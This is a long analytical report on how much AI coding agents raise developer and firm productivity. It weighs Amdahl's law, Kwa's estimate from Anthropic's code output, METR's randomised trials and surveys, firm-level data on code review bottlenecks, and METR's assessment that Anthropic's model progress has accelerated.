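The limits look severe partly because they assume that agents only write code. Agents also test programs, find bugs and update old code. According to Sonar, maintenance takes another 19% of the week, testing 12% and security issues 4%. If agents did all of this and the coding instantly, 33% of the week would remain and the limit would be about 3 times. The tenfold gain that Favaro and Clark describe would require agents to remove at least 90% of the hours, including much of the time developers spend on meetings, design work and conversations with customers.

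Some of those hours are needed only because the team is large. If one developer with agents replaced a team of five, that developer wouldn't have to explain a design to four colleagues or wait for them to agree. Amdahl's law assumes the remaining work is fixed, so it leaves out this saving. But a smaller team still has to talk to customers, and delegating work to agents creates new tasks, such as reviewing their code. Favaro and Clark write that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of code has grown, and they explain this by Amdahl's law.

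The law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but people usually do more of whatever has become faster. In a May note, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the same work takes six hours. The speed uplift, or how many times faster a given set of tasks becomes, is then 8/6, or 1.33. But the engineer may still spend four hours on each kind of work, and so produce four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the speed uplift on the new set of tasks is 12/8, or 1.5.

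Value uplift is how many times more useful work the engineer delivers, allowing for the change in tasks. METR shows that it should fall between the two speed figures if the engineer divides the day sensibly. It is 1.41 in METR's example, using METR's formula for value. The gap between the two speed figures widens as the speed-up grows. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the speed uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, and the value uplift is 2.24. The transcript and Codex estimates both cover tasks that people chose to do with AI available, so they probably overstate the value uplift.

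### What eight times as much code implies

The best-known figure for output per developer comes from Anthropic. Favaro and Clark report that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before agents. They give the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, but the difference probably matters little because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. They warn that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

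Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked in July 2026 what value uplift the figure implies. The calculation starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer from the people he asked, and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Each doubling of code multiplies value by about 1.41.

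The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. This elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. It is zero for left and right shoes, since a second left shoe is useless without a second right one, and high for butter and margarine. Amdahl's law is the special case in which the elasticity is zero, so extra code is useless unless everything else keeps up.

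Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research, so Kwa tried a range of values. For each, he calculated how much agents must have sped up coding for code output to rise eightfold, assuming that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Value uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
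| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The value uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers should move their time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code in less time would then require an enormous speed-up from agents, which would free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers should spend most of their time on coding. A much smaller speed-up would then be enough to produce eight times as much code, but it would apply to nearly the whole working day.

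This cancellation is partly luck. Kwa shows that the elasticity has almost no effect when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's reported factor of eight happens to be close to that. If Anthropic had reported 50 times as much code, the same equations would give a value uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 13.5 at an elasticity of 2. Kwa's result therefore barely depends on the elasticity for this one observation, but companies with other figures can't assume the same.

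Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out a strict bottleneck. If extra code were useless without more of the other work, researchers who coded half the time could at most double their useful code, since they would spend the time they saved on the other half of the job. They produced eight times as much code, so Kwa infers that the extra code had some value. But someone already confident that other work is a bottleneck could instead conclude from the same figure that Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code they don't need.

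### How much of the extra code counts

Kwa considers several reasons to lower the estimate, including that agents probably speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. When he assumes a speed-up of 9 to 45 times for routine code and 2 to 4 times for the rest, the value uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

Agents may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when allowed to use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold increase by a central figure of 1.83 to get 4.4, which lowers the value uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more of the increase. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level over the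 next two quarters, although the newer models did not seem much wordier. Kwa concedes that code could become wordier if researchers become too busy to read and trim it.

A harder problem is code that works but is barely useful. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it easy. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. In an internal survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. For one person in METR's transcript study, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time.

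These tasks can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on it, so counting the fixes as four years of work exaggerates their value. But customers benefit from fewer errors. Kwa adds that people may produce code of little value because working with agents is fun.

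After these discounts, Kwa thinks the value uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. Kwa's formula then gives a value uplift of only about 1.6.

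Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, Ryan Greenblatt judged that well-informed employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 times.

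Later evidence fits Kwa's estimate better than Greenblatt's, although it measures the pace of model improvement instead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November finding that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Research also depends on computing power, so its pace should rise by less than each researcher's output. Under a rule of thumb that Kwa takes from Greenblatt, a value uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by 1.77 times. Outsiders can check little of METR's finding, since its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

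Applying Kwa's model to an ordinary software company changes the answer more than any choice of elasticity, because developers there may spend less of their time coding. If they spend 30% of their time coding instead of 50%, eight times as much code gives a value uplift of 8^0.3, or 1.87. If the real increase in code is only 2.5 times, as Rush suspects, the uplift is 1.32. Help with the rest of the job would raise both uplifts. Without it, an accounting-software company with 100 developers that wanted no more software than before would need about 54 of them with the eightfold increase in code, or 76 with the 2.5-fold increase.

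## How much faster do developers work with AI?

The estimates of Anthropic's productivity gain are based on how much code its engineers merged. A more direct method is to time developers on similar work with and without AI. Researchers have tried this since about 2022 but have never agreed on what to measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it, though a single study typically used only five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence does not yet support a simple answer that holds in every setting.

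Most early trials of coding assistants found productivity gains. Peng and colleagues had 95 developers write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot finished about 56% faster. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that this became the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, although it came from GitHub's own researchers and a single two-hour exercise. In later trials by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Copilot users completed 26% more tasks. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), weekly pull requests rose 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at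 all. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) points out that other field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests.

### A slowdown in early 2025

The number of pull requests can rise without more work getting done, because a developer can split one large change into several small ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in the METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

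The 16 developers worked on open-source projects that averaged about 1.1 million lines of code, and they had contributed to their project for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, split up anything that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted each change for the project's normal code review and reported how long they had spent on it, including any revisions after the review.

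Over 246 tasks in METR's trial between February and June 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast a 24% reduction, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. By that later estimate, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 96 minutes with it, while the trial's estimate is about 143 minutes. METR also offered outside specialists in machine learning and economics money for accurate predictions. Their forecasts were even further off, at reductions of 38% and 39% respectively.

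Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, partly by reviewing 143 hours of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other nine. The setting probably left AI little room to help. The developers already knew the code well, like the senior developers who gained little from Copilot. The projects also had strict standards, so working code might still need a lot of revision. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before.

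The paper warned that its result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would slow down the same developers. The models it tested are now several generations old, so the 19% slowdown describes older models. The gap between how fast developers believed they were and how fast they actually were still matters, because much of the later evidence on speed comes from asking developers how much faster they are.

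### Why the follow-up probably understates the gain

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, who completed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again randomly selected the tasks for which developers could use AI, but it paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

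The last column of this table converts the change in time into speed, where 1 means that AI made no difference.

| Trial and group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

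Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they do not rule out that AI made no difference. But METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than they had a year earlier, and that its trial missed much of the gain.

The first problem is that the trial lost many of the developers who were likely to gain most from AI. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 more developers were refusing to do that. Those who refused tended to expect the most from AI. The pay cut probably made this worse, since developers got less money to make up for the inconvenience.

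Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

A few missing tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine of them take two hours each by hand and 5% less with AI, while the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured saving is 5%. Across all ten, AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 19. METR's method compares times in proportion, so a long task counts no more than a short one, but it would still give a saving of about 24% for the full list.

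Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning they could not use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the tasks they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

Developers who ran several agents also had trouble recording their time, because they often turned to something unrelated while an agent worked on a task. If they counted an hour of the agent's work as time spent on the task, they would record an hour that took almost none of their attention. They might also leave out too much time. METR considered the unfinished tasks and the timekeeping less serious than the people and tasks missing from the trial.

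Some developers reported that the quality of their work also differed, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. This could bias the result either way. Writing extra tests with AI makes it look slower in the trial, while careless code saves time now but may take more time later.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much these gaps matter. TFD combined both groups in METR's published data and found a speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had a speedup of about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data, which raised the overall speedup to 20%.

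TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, and the result is still far below the gains that many developers report. It is not an upper limit, though, because the missing tasks may include many that AI speeds up far more than the average task in the data, such as one cut from 20 hours to two. METR thinks that this selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias for the typical contributor. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who are closest to the one developer directing many agents. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the people on whom the case for much smaller teams depends.

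### Trials of agents in 2026

One way to avoid these problems is to give everyone the same task and let everyone use AI, so that nobody can hold back an awkward task or has to give up AI. METR did this in its November 2026 pilot, described earlier. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match eight hours' work with Opus 4.6, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster developers work with AI than without it. People were about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. That would make them about 3.6 times as fast as people working by hand if Opus 4.6 doubles their speed, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 doesn't help. Multiplying the pilot's result by a figure from METR's earlier trials wouldn't give a reliable answer, because those trials involved different models, tasks and people. The pilot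 is better evidence that gains were still growing from one model to the next, at least on this task.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 54 computer-science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe where each player places two symbols per turn. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. Instead of an agent, the other group had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared.

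The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the 15 criteria for the game. Skill also mattered less with the agent, which fits the larger gains that junior developers made with Copilot. Students who had done better on a web programming test built better games with the chatbot, but not with the agent. All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game using only the chatbot. The agent group did not do much better on this second task and scored much lower on questions about their own code.

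A 50-minute exercise with students is weak evidence of how fast professionals work on large codebases. But it suggests that timing only the first version of a program can exaggerate how much time an agent saves, since some of that saving may disappear when someone has to change the program without an agent. A full comparison would time both writing the program and changing it.

None of these trials randomly assigned professional developers to work with or without the agents of late 2026. Such a trial becomes harder to run as agents improve, because the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI are the first to drop out. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. That would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but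 even more of them might refuse to join.

### What developers and their transcripts suggest

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because respondents don't have to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about how much more value people produced with AI. One was how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

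The question about value also covered other years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, estimated 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial was running in March 2025, and its developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The survey respondents were different people and were estimating value rather than time, so both results could be right. But people's recollection of a gain a year later is weak evidence that it happened.

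Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Two of the three questions about value should have produced matching answers but did not. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. One of the seven did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

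METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate, perhaps too much. Their work may also differ from other people's.

The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how large that correction might be. Its developers believed that AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but it had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, a reported threefold speedup would really be about twofold, and the reported gains in value would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.3 times. Nobody has shown that the error stayed the same between 2025 and 2026. It may well have shrunk, because people are unlikely to confuse a job that took an hour with one that took a day.

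The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak support for a large gain, partly because an employer captures most of the value when an employee works faster. Some respondents also named more than their whole salary.

Estimates based on transcripts rely less on memory. In METR's transcript study, described earlier, a model's estimates of task length implied that seven staff members were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code as without AI. The method is strict in one respect, because it counts the time spent on failed or abandoned attempts but gives no credit for their output. The model's estimates also followed human estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. This shows that the model can distinguish long tasks from short ones, but not that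 it gets their lengths right. If it doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but every estimated speedup would double.

METR also asked several of these staff to estimate their own speed-up over a few days. Every answer was lower than the figure from that person's transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. This is striking because people overestimated their gains in the 2025 trial. One reason the transcript figures were higher is that the model compared each person with a general "experienced software engineer", whereas specialists are quicker than that at their own work. METR suggests checking the method by applying it to people in a randomised trial, to see whether the transcripts predict the measured gain.

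The transcripts and the trials also cover different tasks. The transcripts include only work that people chose to give an agent. In the trials, developers chose tasks without knowing whether they could use AI, so their choices probably fell between those they would make with AI and those they would make without it. A person could therefore be ten times as fast in the transcripts and only slightly faster in a trial, with both figures correct.

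### Why speed rises more than value

The speed uplift exceeds the value uplift because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. Similarly, if air fares fall by 90% and a person starts to fly ten times a year instead of once, each extra flight is worth less to them than the old fare, because they would not have paid that much for it.

Suppose a developer at the accounting-software company spends seven and a half hours of an eight-hour day on ordinary work that AI does not speed up. In the other half hour, an agent builds a chart of exchange rates that would have taken 12 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 19.5 hours without AI, so the developer appears to be 2.4 times as fast. But if the chart is worth only as much to the company as one hour of ordinary work, the day has produced 8.5 hours' worth of value instead of eight, or about 1.06 times as much.

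In METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), the value uplift falls between the two speed figures because the speed uplift on the old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made quick, while the speed uplift on the new tasks counts all the time those tasks would have taken without AI. Economists have long used the same reasoning to measure the cost of living when prices change and people buy different things.

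That order assumes people divide their time in the most valuable way and know how much AI helps with each task. The 2025 trial gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. Developers who think an agent is saving them time may keep giving it tasks they would finish sooner by hand. They may also use agents for practice, accepting a loss now in the hope of working faster later. METR concedes that such behaviour could sometimes reverse the order of the three figures.

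A similar problem can arise within a single kind of task. Tamkin and McCrory estimate that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work across the economy, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for that work by 80%. Work that takes a fifth of the time is five times as fast, so under a standard economic assumption total output rises by roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, because people tend to give Claude the parts of a task that it does best. Claude may translate one paragraph into French in a fifth of the time, but it would not necessarily make all of a translator's work five times as fast.

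Programming has the same problem, since "fixing bugs" can mean correcting a misspelt label or a fault that appears once a month for a single customer. An agent could be 20 times as fast at fixing labels but no help with the rare fault. If a developer then fixes hundreds of labels that no customer had noticed, the average time to fix a bug falls sharply, but the software is hardly any better.

The survey's medians fit this pattern, with a threefold gain in speed and at most a twofold gain in value. Kwa (2026) used a formula to infer a gain in value of more than twofold from the amount of code at Anthropic. This result is hard to compare with the survey's, which comes from people's impressions, and neither includes a comparison with people working without AI.

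Developers' overall gain is smaller than their gain on individual tasks, because AI speeds up only part of their work (Amdahl's law). Suppose tasks like those in the trials take up half of a developer's week. If those tasks take 18% less time, as they did for METR's returning developers, the developer saves 9% of the week and can do about 1.1 times as much work overall. If the developer does them three times as fast, as the median survey respondent reported, they save a third of the week and can do 1.5 times as much. A company of 100 developers that wanted no more software than before would need 91 of them in the first case and 67 in the second.

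## Does more code become more finished software?

Trials time individual developers on individual tasks, but a company benefits only if it finishes more software or needs fewer people to finish the same amount. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) followed work at 718 firms from the first line of code to release. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The data cover about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes on GitHub, meetings, and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They also include issues, which are entries in a tracking program such as Jira that each describe one piece of work for a team.

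Firms chose when to adopt AI tools, so a before-and-after comparison would also pick up the effects of anything else that changed at the time. Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change over the same period at firms that had not adopted the tools. If a firm's pull requests rise from 100 to 130 a month after it adopts agents, while those at firms without agents rise from 100 to 107, the estimated effect is 30 minus 7, or 23 pull requests a month. The design is "staggered" because firms adopted at different times, so a late adopter can serve as a comparison for an early one.

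| Outcome | After adopting coding assistants | After adopting coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (not significant) | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (not significant) | 23% more |
| Completed issues | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Completed epics | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

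A team completes an issue when its code goes live. An epic is a whole feature or project. The euro invoices would be an epic, and storing a currency with every amount would be one of its issues. Chance could explain the small rises in completed issues and epics. For agents, Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, which is less than half of the 30% rise in code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The study did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases because, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity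 — but does that translate to final outputs?*, those agents can't release software themselves. The 30% therefore probably reflects the earlier tools. In four large app stores, the number of new apps has grown since early 2025, but downloads and reviews have not, which suggests that many of the new apps have few or no users.

Even if nothing went wrong after the coding stage, 30% more code should not produce 30% more software. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa used for Anthropic, a firm whose developers spend 30% of their time coding would produce 1.3^0.3 times as much software, a gain of about 8%. That is below Chen and Stratton's ceiling of 12%. If developers spent half their time coding, the gain would be 14%, just above the ceiling. So the flat issue count alone does not show that something is holding the extra code back. The evidence for that comes from the firms' review records.

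### The review bottleneck

After firms adopted agents, their code reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An AI-generated article about the study, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), adds that reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests did not get larger. This suggests that first drafts got worse. One junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer had time to look at the junior's work about once a week.

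Chen and Stratton explain these results with a model in which AI changes both how much code reaches the reviewer and how good it is. Suppose a reviewer at the accounting-software company gets ten pull requests a week and spends an hour on each. Two of them need revision, and checking each revision takes another half hour, so reviewing takes 11 hours a week. Agents then raise the number of pull requests by 23% and double the share that needs revision. Reviewing now takes almost 15 hours. If the reviewer still has only 11, either a queue builds up or each change gets about a quarter less time.

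Jellyfish gave a more optimistic account of an early version of the paper, which covered 500 companies, and wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. This could be true of the code firms merge even if agents' first drafts are worse, because review is meant to catch bad drafts.

Firms could also have used the extra speed to cut staff instead of finishing more work. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment after firms adopted agents. Based on LinkedIn profiles, they can rule out a decline of more than 2.9% in total staff. For engineers, based on activity on Jellyfish, they can rule out only a decline of more than 13.8%. The smaller limit for total staff doesn't exclude substantial cuts to engineering, since a firm where one employee in five is an engineer could cut a tenth of its engineers and lose only 2% of its workforce.

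### Testing the design

The method works only if early adopters would otherwise have developed like firms that adopted later or not at all. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long a firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and pilots, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This is convincing for two firms that adopted a few months apart, but less so for firms that never adopted. A firm may also change something else when it adopts agents. Pipeline Mag suggests that stricter approval rules, which firms introduced after outages, could explain some of the extra reviewing. But if agents' code caused the outages, the stricter rules would also be an effect of agents.

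The study also counts a firm as an adopter even if only a few of its developers use the tools. Chen and Stratton think this is why their coding gains are at the low end of recent estimates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an average can hide much larger gains at a single company. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. Pull requests had also become larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

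He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, excluding the part of the rise that happened in the same months whether or not a developer used the tools. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came with further use. The heaviest quarter of users submitted about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users gained nothing. Productive developers may use AI more, so these differences may not all be effects of AI. But if gains grow with use, Chen and Stratton's data may end too early to show the full effect, since Claude Code had been out for only 13 months by March 2026. He and colleagues had no record of completed issues, so they can't show how much the extra pull requests achieved.

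Issue counts are a better measure of output than lines of code, but teams could write larger issues when coding takes less effort. Chen and Stratton checked this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change. Their check would probably miss improvements in how well a feature works, and it cannot cover useful work that nobody recorded as an issue. The count also depends on how many issues people plan. If the accounting-software company plans 50 issues a quarter and its developers already finish them all, the bottleneck is in planning rather than review, and agents can't raise the number to 60 until someone decides what the other ten should be.

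The percentages in the table come from the paper's August version. Its data end about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so they cover almost none of firms' experience with the agents of late 2026. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. The update covers 445 million events at 655 firms. Woodruff, who writes a newsletter about software, thinks it supports the view that developers now produce code faster than others can read it.

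### Are reviews getting slower or more lenient?

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), a study for the ESEM software-engineering conference, seems to contradict Chen and Stratton. Awan compared the work of 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they adopted agents, and used 228 developers in repositories without agent activity as controls. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The only large effect Awan attributes to agents is that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Developers also tested slightly more, and their coding effort stayed the same.

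Both trends can be real, because Chen and Stratton estimate how review times changed at firms that adopted agents relative to firms that didn't. Suppose an average review used to take ten hours at both kinds of firm, and now takes nine hours at firms with agents and eight at firms without them. Reviews are then faster everywhere, but agents have made them an hour longer than they would otherwise have been.

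Awan found that agents had no clear effect on reviews, while Chen and Stratton found that agents lengthened them. The difference in setting may explain this. Chen and Stratton studied companies, whereas Awan used AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from public GitHub projects, where a maintainer can often ignore a change that a company would have to deal with. Some of Awan's control developers may also have used AI without leaving a trace in the repository, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

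Reviews can also take longer even as reviewers pay less attention, because a pull request may spend most of the review time waiting. Both happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Even so, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer.

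Evidence on revisions is less consistent. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes went through no more rounds of review than others, while *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found 11.8% more rounds. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that even studies of the same AIDev data disagree on whether agents' changes take more or less effort to review, depending on which agents and repositories they include. So the extra revisions in Chen and Stratton's data may not occur everywhere.

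Reviewers may also become more lenient as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, and found that they approved more and scrutinised less as they gained experience. They could have become careless, or they could have been responding sensibly to better code, since all four agents received updates during the study period.

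The company in the study by He and colleagues got around its review bottleneck mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company began allowing some changes without human approval. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure can miss faults that take longer to appear. AI reviewers do not yet match human reviewers, however. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. Review therefore limits output mainly at firms that require a person to read each change, and whether a firm can safely drop that requirement depends on the quality of the code.

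### Faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic may be a company where faster coding does produce better results. Its product is AI models, and METR estimated in its November assessment that these have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, by METR's estimate, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

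The estimate depends on an index that combines many benchmarks, which Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace.

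Outsiders can't settle these questions without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what it had to leave out, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed somewhat about the result.

Anthropic's public statements don't fill the gap. In an August report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR used figures from a private version of that report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers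 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

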